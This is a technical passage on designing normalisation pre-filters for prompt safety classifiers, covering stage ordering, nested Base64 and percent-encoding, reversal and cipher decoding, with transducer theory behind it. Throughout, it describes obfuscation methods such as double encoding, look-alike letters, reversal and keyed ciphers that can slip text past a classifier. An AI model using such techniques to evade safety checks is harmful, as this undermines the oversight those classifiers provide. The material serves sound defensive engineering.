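A stage can safely run before a decoder if it doesn't change any character that the encoding uses. Compatibility decomposition meets this condition for Base64, because it doesn't change ASCII text. Deleting invisible characters also meets it. Case folding, leetspeak tables and collapsing repeated letters do not meet it. Deleting punctuation is also unsafe, because it removes the percent signs that a percent-decoder needs.

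The two safe stages should in fact run before the decoder, because a Base64 decoder doesn't recognise full-width characters or a run with a zero-width space in the middle. But they are also needed afterwards. The string "772D772B772U" is plain ASCII, so the first folding does nothing to it, but it decodes to "ｃａｔ" in full-width letters. No single position for the folding stage handles both of these inputs:

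| Input | Fold, then decode | Decode, then fold | Fold, decode, fold again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ｙ２Ｆ０ | cat | Y2F0 | cat |
| 772D772B772U | ｃａｔ | cat | cat |

The second folding adds no states to the composed machine.

Look-alike mapping should come before case folding. The Cyrillic capitals "САТ" look like the Latin "CAT", so the table maps all three letters correctly. Folding case first would turn them into "сат", and the small Cyrillic "т" does not look like a Latin "t". Leetspeak decoding should come after undoing any letter shift. For example, "p4g" is "c4t" in ROT13. Undoing the shift first gives "c4t" and then "cat", but reading the 4 as an "a" first gives "pag" and then "cnt".

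This leads to the following order:

1. Apply compatibility decomposition and delete accents and invisible characters.
2. Decode percent-encoding, Base64 and similar encodings, and undo letter shifts.
3. Repeat step 1 on the result.
4. Map foreign look-alikes to Latin letters, with a table that leaves ASCII alone.
5. Fold case and replace leetspeak.

Within step 2, percent-decoding should usually come before Base64 decoding, because web software often percent-encodes the equals signs at the end of a Base64 string. The look-alike table in step 4 could also run before the decoder, since it doesn't change ASCII characters, but then it too would have to run twice.

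### Idempotence, commutativity and equality

An engineer can check three properties of a chain without relying on hand-picked examples.

A stage is **idempotent** if running it a second time changes nothing. A lookup table is idempotent if it leaves all of its own outputs unchanged, which a program can check entry by entry. Unicode's skeletons are meant to be idempotent, but the Unicode Consortium notes that versions before 7.0 were not always so, because of production problems.

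A chain of idempotent stages may not be idempotent. Suppose a chain folds case and then applies NFKD. The input "ᴮᴼᴼᴷ" consists of small raised capitals, which case folding does not change because Unicode gives them no lower-case forms. NFKD then turns them into "BOOK", and a second run of the chain turns that into "book".

Decoders are usually not idempotent. A percent-decoder turns "%2563" into "%63" on the first pass and "c" on the second, and ROT13 turns "cat" into "png" and then back into "cat". The idempotence test is therefore most useful for the folding stages on their own.

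Two stages **commute** if they give the same result in either order. Case folding commutes with a leetspeak table that maps digits to lowercase letters, because case folding changes neither. Removing invisible characters does not commute with collapsing repeated spaces. If a zero-width space separates two ordinary spaces, collapsing first leaves both ordinary spaces in the output, whereas removing the zero-width space first leaves only one.

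If two idempotent stages A and B commute, the chain "A, then B" is idempotent. Running it twice applies A, B, A, B. Swapping the middle two gives A, A, B, B, which is the same as A, B. If every pair of stages in a longer chain commutes, all orders give the same result, because swapping neighbours can produce any order.

Two machines are **equal** if they give the same output for every input. A fused machine equals its chain if the program that built it is correct, but engineers may later simplify the machine or rewrite it by hand, and then it is worth checking whether the two are still equal.

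A program that can test equality can also test the other two properties. For idempotence, it composes the stage with itself and compares the result with the original. For commutativity, it composes the two stages in both orders and compares the results.

The space squeezer from the first section, a small example, has two states: T, after text, and S, after a space. Composing the squeezer with itself reaches only the state pairs (T, T) and (S, S). On the first space, both copies write a space and move to S. On further spaces, the first copy writes nothing, so the second has nothing to read. The pairs behave exactly like T and S, so the squeezer is idempotent.

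### When equality is decidable

Whether a program can always test equality depends on the kind of machine. Veanes and colleagues summarise the known results:

| Kind of machine | Equality |
|---|---|
| Finite-state transducers in general | undecidable |
| Finite-state transducers with a fixed maximum number of outputs per input | decidable |
| Finite-state transducers with at most one output per input | decidable |
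| Symbolic transducers without registers, with at most one output per input | decidable |
| Symbolic transducers with registers | undecidable, even with at most one output per input |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, but an algorithm may still give the right answer for a particular pair of machines.

For rational functions, which give at most one output per input, the program first checks that both machines accept the same inputs, a standard test on automata. It then runs them side by side on the same text and keeps track of the pairs of states they can reach, ignoring dead ends. For each pair it records the leftover, which is the part that one machine has already written and the other has not. The machines differ if any of these things happens:

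- The outputs already disagree at some position.
- Two paths reach the same pair of states with different leftovers.
- The input can end while something is left over.

The second condition works because any ending that completes one path also completes the other and adds the same text to the outputs in both cases. The same text can't cancel two different leftovers. The search always ends because there are finitely many pairs of states.

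For symbolic transducers, Veanes and colleagues use a solver to compare the formulas on the transitions. Their basic algorithm can establish that two machines differ without finding an input that shows the difference, so they use a separate procedure to search for one. An engineer needs such an input to see what went wrong.

For most stages of a pre-filter, it is decidable whether two transducers are equivalent. Undoing a Caesar cipher with an unknown shift gives at most 26 readings per input, and equivalence is decidable when the number of outputs has a fixed limit. Decoding leetspeak has no such limit, but a transducer that replaces each character with exactly one character can be treated as an automaton that reads pairs of characters, and equivalence of automata is decidable.

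Registers rule out a general equality test only if they can hold unlimited values. Two registers that count up and down without limit, and can be tested for zero, are enough to simulate any computer program. A general equality test could then be used to decide whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible. The register in a Base64 decoder holds at most six bits, so the test still works there.

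### Checks on real web sanitisers

A sanitiser is a function that rewrites users' text so that a browser will not run it as code when it appears on a web page. In *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK* (2011), Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues tested several real sanitisers for the three properties. They translated the sanitisers into Bek, the language D'Antoni and Veanes later used for their decoders, and compiled them to symbolic transducers.

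The order was worth testing because, in Google's CTemplate framework, applying the JavaScript sanitiser before the HTML one allows some attacks that the opposite order prevents. In earlier work on a large web application, some of the same researchers had also found that the order of sanitisers varied and that the application often applied the same sanitiser twice, although it was not idempotent.

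The largest set that Hooimeijer and colleagues checked came from Internet Explorer 8's filter for injected code. They extracted 21 sanitisers and could translate 17 into Bek. The other four had to store a character list of unlimited length, which Bek does not allow. For each of the 136 pairs, they computed which inputs each sanitiser changes. Only one pair had any such inputs in common, and both sanitisers changed those inputs in the same way. They concluded that the order doesn't matter. The check took less than two seconds, whereas trying every order would have meant testing about 356 trillion chains.

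However, this check, as described, is not quite sufficient, because two stages can change different inputs and still give different results depending on their order. If one stage only turns "a" into "b" and another only turns "b" into "c", then "a" becomes "c" when the first stage runs first and "b" when it runs second. Composing each pair of stages in both orders and comparing the results would catch this.

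They did make that comparison for seven versions of HTMLEncode, a common sanitiser that replaces characters such as "&" and "<" with codes. Four versions came from internal sources, and freelance programmers wrote the other three from the same English description. Only 6 of the 21 pairs commuted, meaning they gave the same result in either order (the paper counts each pair twice, as 12 of 42, or 28.6%). All six pairs came from a group of four equivalent versions, so no two different versions commuted. The differences were small. For example, one freelancer's version encoded the hyphen and another's did not. One version failed to encode the single quote, and the same omission had recently made an attack on Google Analytics possible.

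None of the seven encoders was idempotent, because they all turn "&" into "&amp;amp;", which contains another "&" for a second run to encode. In a separate set of 24 programs, all 17 Internet Explorer sanitisers were idempotent, but only two of the other seven programs were.

Hooimeijer and colleagues also searched backwards from known attack strings for inputs that a sanitiser would turn into them. None of the seven versions of HTMLEncode could output any of the attack strings meant for ordinary HTML, but all but one could output at least one string meant for an HTML attribute, a setting for which HTMLEncode is not designed. Checking one version against the whole set of strings took 36 to 39 seconds.

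Most of the work was translation. Each Internet Explorer sanitiser took several hours to translate by hand, and the seven versions of HTMLEncode took about three days in total. The results apply to the original code only if the translations are correct. Writing a pre-filter in such a language from the start would avoid the need to translate it.

### Decode before checking

Web security has a rule that a program should decode its input before validating it, and should not decode it again afterwards. Microsoft's web server broke the first half of this rule when it searched addresses for a forbidden string before decoding them.

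The rule against decoding text after the check is easy to break when different teams write different parts of a system. Suppose a filter blocks "cat" and receives "%2563%2561%2574". It decodes the text once, gets "%63%61%74", finds no "cat" and accepts it. A later component then decodes the text again and gets "cat". Each component may work correctly on its own, but the second decoding happens after the check.

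Any other rewriting after the check can cause the same failure. If a later stage deletes invisible characters from a prompt, the main model may receive a word that was not in the text the classifier checked. Hooimeijer and colleagues report a related fault in Internet Explorer's filter, which rewrote some pages without JavaScript into pages with valid JavaScript.

In web software, the usual remedy is to decode in one place and have every later component treat the checked text as final. Another is to reject input that still contains encoded text after one round of decoding. A language model makes the first remedy unreliable because it can decode text itself while answering. Giving the model the pre-filter's output instead of the original prompt doesn't solve this, since the model can decode any encoded text left in that output, such as "%63%61%74". The model's tools, such as a browser that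 opens a web address, may also decode text. The pre-filter therefore has to remove at least as many layers of encoding as the model and its tools can.

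## Encodings nested inside encodings

Base64 text consists of ordinary characters, so someone can encode it again as often as they like:

| Layers of Base64 | Text | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cat | 3 |
| 1 | Y2F0 | 4 |
| 2 | WTJGMA== | 8 |
| 3 | V1RKR01BPT0= | 12 |

A pre-filter that decodes once turns the last of these texts into "WTJGMA==", which a small classifier may not be able to read either. The pre-filter could instead decode a fixed number of times, or decode until the text stops changing (full decoding). A finite-state transducer can remove any fixed number of layers, but it can't do full decoding for either Base64 or percent-encoding.

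### A fixed number of layers

Composing the 85-state Base64 decoder with itself gives a machine that removes two layers of encoding at once and has at most 85² = 7,225 states. The limit is 85³ = 614,125 states for three layers and 85ᵏ for k layers.

Many of these states cannot lead to a valid decoding. The first decoder stores up to six bits of the next byte, and the second decoder accepts that byte only if it is the code of a Base64 character. Ignoring padding, only 28 of the 85 possible stored bit sequences can begin such a code. That leaves at most 28 × 85 = 2,380 states for two layers and 28² × 85 = 66,640 for three, so each further layer still multiplies the limit by 28.

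Replacing repeated sweeps with a single one sometimes requires many more states. In *Computational and Descriptional Power of Nondeterministic Iterated Uniform Finite-State Transducers*, Kutrib, Malcher and colleagues (2022) studied transducers that run repeatedly over their own output and always write as many characters as they read. They proved that a nondeterministic automaton with at most 2nᵏ states can replace k sweeps of an n-state transducer, and that some tasks require at least nᵏ states. For example, a ten-state transducer can check in three sweeps whether the length of a row of a's is divisible by 1,000, since each sweep can cross out all but every tenth letter. An ordinary automaton needs at least 1,000 states for the same check.

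Keeping the decoders separate takes less memory. Ten Base64 decoders running side by side store at most 60 leftover bits in total, while the composed machine can have up to 85¹⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, states.

A chain of k plain Base64 decoders removes exactly k layers, so it garbles a text that has fewer. To handle any number of layers up to k, each decoder has to leave invalid input unchanged. The composed machine is still finite-state, but as with any tentative decoding, it has to guess whether the input is valid or make two passes.

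### Full decoding of Base64

The proof uses a strict decoder, which decodes a text if the whole text is valid Base64 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A valid text consists of complete groups of four characters, with padding where necessary, spare bits set to zero and no characters outside the alphabet. These rules give every text exactly one encoding. Full decoding always ends because each step shortens the text.

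Consider the strings that fully decode to "a". The letter itself is one of them, because a single character isn't valid Base64. The others are its encoding "YQ==", the encoding of that, "WVE9PQ==", and so on. Encoding n characters gives 4⌈n/3⌉ characters, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so these strings have the lengths

1, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32, 44, 60, 80, 108, …

Each length is at least four thirds of the previous one, so the gap after a string of length n is at least n/3, and the gaps grow without bound.

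Now suppose that a finite-state transducer could do full decoding. The preimage of "a" would then be an infinite regular language, so it would contain strings whose lengths form an infinite arithmetic progression with some fixed step d. But beyond a certain length, the gaps between successive string lengths in the preimage are all larger than d, so no such progression can exist. Full decoding of Base64 is therefore not a rational relation, and even a nondeterministic transducer can't do it.

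Real decoders are often less strict. If a decoder ignores the spare bits, as the Base64 specification allows, "a" has 16 encodings instead of one, but all have four characters. The lengths stay the same at every layer, so the proof still works. A readability test makes no difference either, because every layer consists of printable characters.

The programming language Go has a strict Base64 mode that checks the spare bits but still skips line breaks. Extra line breaks in any layer produce strings of other lengths, so the proof doesn't cover this decoder.

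### Full decoding of percent-encoding

In percent-encoding, "%41" stands for "A" and "%25" stands for the percent sign. A second layer of encoding can therefore turn "%41" into "%2541", and a third can turn that into "%252541". Each layer adds two characters, so the lengths (3, 5, 7 and so on) form an arithmetic progression. The strings also form a regular language, since each consists of a percent sign, zero or more copies of "25", and then "41".

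A single transducer can collapse this whole chain. When the 24-state percent-decoder reads "%25", it writes a percent sign and returns to its state for ordinary text. If it instead writes nothing and goes to its state for a lone percent sign, it can use that percent sign as the start of another code. On "%252541", the changed machine reads the "%", skips "25" twice and writes "A" when it has read "41". The change alters only one transition and adds no states.

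But this machine doesn't do full decoding, because digits can be encoded too. The code "%33" stands for "3", and that "3" can become part of another code. Take a row of percent signs followed by a row of 3s. The decoder leaves every percent sign except the last unchanged, because the character after it is another percent sign. It turns the last percent sign and the two 3s after it into one "3". Each pass therefore removes one percent sign and one 3, for as long as there is a percent sign with two 3s after it:

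| Input | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| %%%333 | %%33 | %3 | %3 |
| %%%3333 | %%333 | %33 | 3 |
| %%%33333 | %%3333 | %333 | 33 |

Repeated percent-decoding reduces a row of n percent signs followed by 3s to a single "3" if and only if the number of 3s is n + 1.

If a finite-state transducer did full decoding, the preimage of "3" would be regular. An automaton for that preimage could run side by side with one that checks whether a text consists of percent signs followed by 3s. The two together would accept exactly the strings of n percent signs and n + 1 3s. No finite automaton can do that, for the same reason that none accepts exactly the strings aⁿbⁿ. **Full decoding of percent-encoding is therefore not a rational relation either.**

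This proof holds only if the decoder treats a lone percent sign as ordinary text, and not all decoders do. Go's *net/url* (2021), a bug report about Go's library for web addresses, gives the example "%%32%65". The WHATWG standard for web addresses decodes it to "%2e", but Go's library returned an error. Adobe lists a similar string, "%%33%63", as an example of nested encoding. One decoding pass turns it into "%3c", and a second turns that into "<".

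### Rules that rewrite their own output

Linguists met the same limit in their work on spelling and pronunciation rules. C. Douglas Johnson's condition, mentioned earlier, is that a rule must not rewrite its own output. Karttunen, in *Finite-state Constraints*, illustrates it with a rule that may insert "ab" before any "b". Starting from "ab", there are two ways to go on applying the rule:

| Next insertion | Results |
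|---|---|
| Inside the pair just inserted | aabb, aaabbb, aaaabbbb, … |
| To the right of the pair just inserted | aabb, aababb, aabababb, … |

The strings in the second row form a regular language, but those in the first row don't, because each has two blocks of equal length, one of a's and one of b's. Johnson observed that linguists' rules move along a word in one direction, as in the second row, and so need only finite-state machines. Repeated percent-decoding works like the first row, because the "3" from one pass becomes part of the code that the next pass decodes.

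Mohri and Sproat state the condition a little more generally, allowing a rule to apply to its own output a limited number of times. This corresponds to decoding a fixed number of layers.

A rule that breaks the condition can still be finite-state. Yli-Jyrä (2017), in *Forgotten Islands of Regularity in Phonology*, cites the spell checker hunspell, which forms words such as "glossiest" from "glossy" by replacing the ending. A word can go through any number of these rules, each working on the output of the last. The suffix rules are equivalent to a finite-state transducer because they change only the right-hand end of the word. The chain of 25s is another such case. Yli-Jyrä also notes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of repeated rules is finite-state, so each encoding may need its own proof.

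### What a repeated transducer can compute

A finite-state step, repeated without limit, can simulate any computer program. Kaplan and Kay make this point about rewriting rules, using Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of states and a tape of symbols. At each step, it reads and changes one symbol and moves one place left or right.

A string can record such a machine's tape, state and position. For example, "1q10" can mean that the tape contains 110 and that the machine is in state q, reading the second symbol. If the machine then writes 0, moves right and switches to state r, the next string is "10r0". Only the part of the string around the state changes, so a finite-state transducer can make the change and copy everything else. Running the transducer repeatedly carries out the whole computation.

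The transducer must be able to lengthen the string because the tape may need to grow. Base64 and percent-decoders never lengthen their input. Kutrib and colleagues proved that nondeterministic transducers that preserve length and can make any number of sweeps recognise exactly the context-sensitive languages. These are the languages that a nondeterministic program can recognise with memory proportional to the length of the input. *A Computation Model with Automatic Functions and Relations as Primitive Operations* (2022) points out that a related model becomes more powerful when each step can add a constant number of characters.

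According to Kutrib and colleagues, a deterministic transducer accepts only regular languages if the number of sweeps grows more slowly than the logarithm of the input length, but with logarithmic growth it can accept some non-regular ones. For instance, it can test whether a text's length is a power of two by repeatedly crossing out every second letter, which takes about ten sweeps for 1,024 letters. The number of Base64 layers that fit into a text also grows with the logarithm of its length, because each layer makes the text at least a third longer.

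### The cost of a decoding loop

An ordinary program can easily decode text fully. Debian's *decoder_test.go*, a test file for a decoder of web-address and hexadecimal codes, does it with a loop of a few lines that keeps decoding the text until it finds no encoded segments.

For Base64, the loop has little work to do. Each layer leaves at most three quarters of the text, so the total that the program handles for n characters is at most

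n + (3/4)n + (9/16)n + … = 4n.

Other encodings shrink the text faster:

| Encoding | Left after each layer, at most | Total for n characters, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1/8 | 1.14n |
| Hexadecimal | 1/2 | 2n |
| Base32 | 5/8 | 2.67n |
| Base64 | 3/4 | 4n |

With padding, a prompt of 10,000 characters can hold at most 25 layers of Base64, and only if the message inside is very short. A message of 1,000 characters fits with seven layers, since an eighth would make it 10,044 characters long.

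If only part of the prompt is encoded, the rest doesn't shrink with each decoding. But even a program that rereads all 10,000 characters for each of 25 layers reads only 250,000 characters, which takes about 6 milliseconds at the slowest fused speed in Saarikivi and colleagues' table.

No finite-state transducer can replace the decoding loop, even though the loop runs in time proportional to n. This is consistent with a theorem that Yli-Jyrä describes, which says that a finite-state transducer can do the job of any single-tape Turing machine whose running time grows more slowly than n log n. The theorem doesn't apply to the loop, because the loop runs on a computer that can jump to any place in its memory. A single-tape machine would take longer, because its head has to travel back and forth along the tape to move text around.

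Percent-encoding can make a simple loop slow, because a pass may remove only two characters. A row of 5,000 percent signs followed by 5,001 3s takes 5,000 passes, in which the program reads about 25 million characters. A better program goes through the input once and keeps its output in a list. Whenever the last three characters in the list form a code, it replaces them with the character they stand for and checks again. On "%%333", the list changes like this:

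| Character read | List before replacement | List after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| % | % | % |
| % | %% | %% |
| 3 | %%3 | %%3 |
| 3 | %%33 | %3 |
| 3 | %33 | 3 |

Each replacement removes two characters, so the number of replacements is at most half the length of the input. A percent sign occurs only at the start of a code, so codes can't overlap and decoding one never destroys another. The order of replacements therefore doesn't matter, and the result is the same as with full decoding.

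When a prompt can mix several encodings, the loop has to include all the decoders. The string "%59%32%46%30" is percent-encoding around Base64, and "JTYzJTYxJTc0" is Base64 around percent-encoding. Both decode to "cat", but running each decoder once in a fixed order misses one of them. Letter shifts should stay outside the loop, because applying ROT13 twice restores the original text and the loop would never end. The program can instead try the 26 shifts separately at each layer.

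Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) recommend using this kind of loop to catch nested encodings and scanning the text again at every level, in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, a paper on AI agents that shop and pay for people. They didn't test nested encodings, and their own scanner had no decoder for Base64 or web addresses. Scanning every level is useful because a decoder sometimes garbles ordinary text, but the classifier may then have to read up to four times as much text, or more if much of the prompt is plain.

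### Limiting the depth

Some programs, such as Gitleaks, stop decoding after a fixed number of layers. Gitleaks searches code for passwords and keys published by accident. According to release notes on GitLab, its version 8.20.0 added repeated decoding with a setting for the maximum depth. The default is 0, which turns decoding off.

A pre-filter with a depth limit should flag or reject any prompt that is still encoded when it reaches the limit. If it passes the text on, one extra layer is enough to hide a message from the classifier. For Base64 alone there is little reason to set a low limit, since a limit of 25 covers any nesting that fits into 10,000 characters with padding.

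### Rejecting text with several layers

Web software often refuses such input. OWASP's *public interface Encoder* describes how ESAPI, the web-security nonprofit's Java library, does this. ESAPI's *canonicalize* method can undo HTML codes, percent-encoding and JavaScript codes, and the library's validator runs it before checking any input. By default, the method raises an error if the input has more than one layer or mixes encodings. Programmers can switch off either restriction, and the method then decodes all layers but still logs a warning. Base64 isn't among the default encodings, so a pre-filter for prompts would have to add a decoder for it.

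Rejecting nested encodings is easier than fully decoding them, because the filter only has to detect a second layer. For percent-encoding, it checks whether the text still contains a code after one decoding pass. An automaton that detects a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits has four states. Combining it with the 24-state decoder gives an automaton with at most 96 states that recognises every input to reject. These inputs include the rows of percent signs and 3s that no finite-state transducer can fully decode, if a code remains after the first pass.

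The usual argument for rejecting doubly encoded input is that ordinary people don't encode things twice. The documentation of BoxLang, a programming language with a similar function, says such data "should be regarded as an attack". The argument is less convincing for prompts to a language model. A web address that contains another often has two layers of percent-encoding, and people paste such addresses into prompts. Programmers also ask questions about encodings, such as "Why does %2541 become %41?" A strict filter rejects this question, and full decoding turns it into "Why does A become A?"

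Checks for mixed encoding also cause false alarms. OWASP warns that *canonicalize* doesn't work properly on web addresses and provides a separate method for them. If an address contains "&parameter=", *canonicalize* decodes "&para" as the HTML code for the paragraph sign ¶ and reports mixed encoding.

A pre-filter should probably decode the layers and give the classifier both the original and the decoded text, rather than reject the input. Rejection makes more sense in a form field for a name or a date, where nobody has a reason to enter encoded text.

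### Decompression

The argument about computation depends on decoding making the text shorter, but decompression makes it longer. Gzip, a common compression format, can shrink very repetitive text about a thousandfold. A prompt with 10,000 characters of Base64 decodes to 7,500 bytes, which could decompress to more than 7 million characters. Compressed data inside compressed data can grow even more.

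A decoding loop that includes decompression may also never finish. Programmers have built gzip files that decompress to exact copies of themselves. A loop that keeps decoding until nothing is left to decode runs forever on such a file, but one that stops when the text no longer changes handles it correctly.

A depth limit alone doesn't solve this, because a single layer can be too large. The program should also limit the total amount of text it produces, and stop decompressing as soon as it reaches that limit instead of measuring the result afterwards. With a limit of ten times the prompt's length, the program can always finish decoding a chain of Base64 layers, because their total output is at most four times that length. It should flag or reject a compressed text that exceeds the limit, just as it does a text with too many layers.

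## Reversed text, transpositions and keyed ciphers

One line of ordinary code turns "tac" back into "cat", but no finite-state transducer can reverse texts of every length. It would have to write the last letter first, then the one before it, and so on, so guessing a single letter in advance is not enough. Finite-state transducers also fail on ciphers that move letters over long distances and on ciphers whose key appears in the prompt. An ordinary program can undo all of these with little computation, although this is harder when the key or the type of cipher is unknown.

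### Reversal

Suppose a finite-state transducer, possibly a nondeterministic one, reverses every string of 2m letters over an alphabet of s letters. **It then has at least sᵐ / (2m + 1) states.** The proof swaps the endings of two runs:

1. Take the sᵐ strings of the form uu, where u is any string of m letters.
2. Choose one successful run for each string and stop it halfway. Note the machine's state and how many letters it has written, which is a number from 0 to 2m.
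3. If the machine had fewer than sᵐ / (2m + 1) states, there would be fewer than sᵐ combinations of a state and a number. Two different strings, uu and vv, would then have the same combination.
4. Follow the run on uu to the halfway point and continue with the second half of the run on vv. This is a successful run on uv, so it should write v backwards and then u backwards.
5. If the machine had written m or more letters by halfway, its output begins with u backwards. If it had written fewer, its output ends with v backwards. Both are wrong, because u and v differ.

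For twenty-letter strings over 26 letters, the bound is 26¹⁰ / 21, which is more than six trillion states. It grows without limit as the strings get longer, so reversal is not a rational relation.

The true number is higher, because two runs that share a state halfway must also have written the same number of letters. Otherwise, swapping their endings would give an output of the wrong length. This removes the division by 2m + 1, so reversing twenty letters takes at least 26¹⁰ states, about 141 trillion. A guessing machine can do it with about 152 trillion. It stores the first ten letters, guesses the rest when it reads the eleventh, writes the whole reversed string at once and then checks its guess. A sequential transducer has to store nineteen letters before it can write anything, so it needs about 8 × 10²⁶ states.

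If the classifier is a list of patterns, the pre-filter doesn't have to reverse the text. A text read backwards contains "cat" exactly when the original contains "tac", which a four-state automaton can search for. The usual drawback is false alarms, since "contact" and "tactic" also contain "tac".

A classifier that is a language model needs the reversed text itself. The pre-filter can reverse the prompt and use a language test to choose between the original and the reversed version. It should delete accents first, because Unicode stores a combining accent after its letter, and reversing the characters one by one would attach the accent to the wrong letter.

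Reversal can also hide another encoding. "Y2F0" is Base64 for "cat", but its reverse, "0F2Y", decodes to unreadable bytes. Like ROT13, reversal restores the original text when applied twice, so it can't go inside a loop that runs until the text stops changing. The program can instead try both directions at each layer.

### Two-way and streaming transducers

A two-way transducer can move left as well as right over its input, which has a marker at each end. To reverse a text, it moves right without writing until it reaches the end marker, then moves left, writing each letter it passes, and stops at the start marker. However long the text is, this takes three states, one for moving right, one for moving left and one for having finished.

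A *regular function* is one that a deterministic two-way transducer can compute. Every rational function is regular, and *Reversible Pebble Transducers* (2025) gives reversal as an example of a regular function that isn't rational.

A two-way transducer makes tentative decoding simple. It can read to the end of a run of hexadecimal digits, check whether they decode to readable text, then go back and write either the decoded text or the original digits. It can also sort a run of accents by combining class, which no one-way transducer can do. After each letter, it goes through the accents once for every combining class and writes only the marks of that class. With two states per class, about 500 states are enough for runs of any length.

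The two-way machine still has only a fixed number of states, but it needs the whole input to be stored so that it can go back, which is no problem for a prompt.

A streaming string transducer reads the input only once, from left to right. Besides its states, it has a fixed number of variables that hold pieces of the output. Each time it reads a character, it can add letters to either end of a variable or join variables together. It can't look inside a variable, and it can't copy one, because each variable may appear only once in an update. For reversal, it needs one state and one variable, x, and puts each new letter at the front:

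| Reads | x afterwards |
|---|---|
| t | t |
| a | at |
| c | cat |

With two variables, it can turn "Alan M. Turing" into "Turing, Alan M.", an example from Muscholl and Puppis. One variable holds the current word, and the other holds all the words before it.

Alur and Černý, in *Expressiveness of streaming string transducers*, prove that these machines compute exactly the regular functions and show how to compose two of them. If the first has m₁ variables and the second has n₂ states and m₂ variables, the composed machine has 2 · m₁ · n₂ · m₂ variables. Reversal followed by the two-state space squeezer therefore takes four variables, counting the squeezer's output as one variable.

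An engineer can still check such stages, because a program can decide whether two deterministic two-way transducers compute the same function. It can therefore also test them for idempotence and commutativity, although the work can grow exponentially with the size of the machines. A program can also decide whether a two-way transducer has a one-way equivalent. According to Muscholl and Puppis, it has one exactly when every long stretch of output that it writes out of order repeats with a short period. A transducer that reverses ordinary text therefore has no one-way equivalent, although one that reverses only rows of a's has one.

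### Transpositions

A transposition cipher keeps the letters of a text but changes their order. In one simple version, the letters in odd positions come first, followed by those in even positions, so "island" becomes "ilnsad". This can be undone by cutting the text in the middle and taking a letter from each half in turn.

Some transpositions are easy for a finite-state transducer to undo. If the cipher swaps neighbouring letters, so that "island" becomes "sialdn", a sequential transducer with 27 states is enough, because it never has to store more than one letter. A transducer can also undo Pig Latin, which turns "cat" into "atcay", for words that begin with a single consonant. It removes the "ay" and moves the last remaining letter to the front, so it has to guess that letter before reading it. It also needs a dictionary, because otherwise it would turn the ordinary word "relay" into "lre".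 Unlike the odd-even cipher, these ciphers only require the machine to store or guess one letter at a time, however long the text is.

**Undoing the odd-even cipher is not a regular function, so two-way transducers can't do it either.** Cutting "aaabbb" in the middle and alternating between the halves gives "ababab". In general, undoing the cipher turns aⁿbⁿ into (ab)ⁿ, and no other string leads to (ab)ⁿ. The set of all strings (ab)ⁿ is regular, since an automaton only has to check that the letters alternate. If undoing the cipher were a regular function, the preimage of this set would also be regular, but the preimage is the set of all aⁿbⁿ, which is not.

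The preimage of a regular language under a two-way transducer is regular, as it is for ordinary transducers. The joint machine in the proof is now a two-way automaton, but two-way automata also recognise only regular languages. Therefore, no two-way transducer can undo the cipher.

Adding markers to the machine doesn't necessarily help. In *Polyregular functions*, Bojańczyk (2018) studies two-way machines that can leave a fixed number of markers, called pebbles, on the input. The machine can move only the pebble it placed last, and must pick that one up before moving the one placed before it. Bojańczyk proves that preimages of regular languages are still regular for these machines. Two markers that moved forward in turn, one in each half of the input, would make the odd-even cipher easy to undo, but the rule about pebbles forbids this. Without the rule, the machines become much more powerful,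 and no algorithm can decide in general whether one of them accepts at least one input.

Applying the cipher is easier than undoing it. A two-way transducer can apply it by writing the letters in odd positions on one pass, then returning to the start and writing those in even positions on a second pass.

The proof about preimages also shows that two-way transducers cannot fully decode nested Base64 or percent-encoding, because the proofs that this decoding isn't finite-state both use a regular language whose preimage is not regular. The proof about sorting accents instead uses the image of a regular language, which can be non-regular for a two-way machine, so it does not rule out the 500-state sorter.

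Ordinary code undoes the odd-even cipher in a few lines:

```
half = (len(text) + 1) // 2
out = ""
for i in range(half):
    out += text[i] + text[half + i : half + i + 1]
```

The program can do this because it can jump to any position in the text and store that position as a number, which needs only a few more digits when the text is much longer. By nearly the same swapping argument as for reversal, a finite-state transducer limited to texts of twenty letters would need at least 26⁹ states, more than five trillion.

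The odd-even cipher is the simplest (k = 2) of a family of ciphers in which the writer puts the text into rows of k letters and reads down the columns. If k is unknown, the pre-filter can try every width. For a prompt of 10,000 characters, scoring only the first 100 letters of each result means scoring about a million letters, which takes little compute. But the writer can also read the columns in a different order. Ten columns have 10! orders, or about 3.6 million, and the number grows quickly with the width.

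### Ciphers with a secret table

A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a table. Caesar shifts use only 26 of the 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible tables.

If the pre-filter has the substitution table, one state is enough. If it doesn't, a nondeterministic transducer can choose any table at the start and use it for the whole text. This takes 26! states, one for each table, and no finite-state transducer can do it with fewer. With fewer states, two tables would share a state in the middle of some long text that uses every letter many times. The machine could then switch from one table to the other and give an output that no single table produces.

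In principle, a finite-state transducer could therefore normalise an unknown substitution, since the number of states it needs doesn't depend on the length of the text, but that number is far too large to be practical. Even a program that stored nothing and tried a billion tables per second would need about 13 billion years to try them all.

People solve such ciphers in newspaper puzzles without trying the tables one by one. A program can start with a table that matches common letters in the ciphertext to common letters in English. It then swaps two entries, keeps the change if the decoded text looks more like English, and repeats. Each step has only 325 possible swaps, and several thousand steps are often enough to solve a text of a few hundred letters.

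A short ciphertext can have many possible solutions. For example, "xqz" could stand for any word with three different letters, such as "cat", "dog" or "sun". Picking one of the 26! possible substitution tables takes log₂ 26! ≈ 88 bits. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits, and if a letter of English carries about 1.5, each letter of ciphertext provides about 3.2 bits of evidence about the table. The solution should therefore be unique after roughly 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters. With much less text than that, the main model can't reliably recover the message either unless it has the key.

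### Keys stated in the prompt

The writer can also give the key in the prompt. Suppose the prompt consists of a key, the sign "#" and a ciphertext of the same length. Each letter of the key gives the shift for one letter of the message, with a = 0, b = 1 and so on. The prompt "milk#nwzu" then means "book":

| Key | m (12) | i (8) | l (11) | k (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | n (13) | w (22) | z (25) | u (20) |
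| Difference | 1 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Message | b | o | o | k |

A program needs one subtraction per letter. It has no search to do, since it knows both the cipher and the key.

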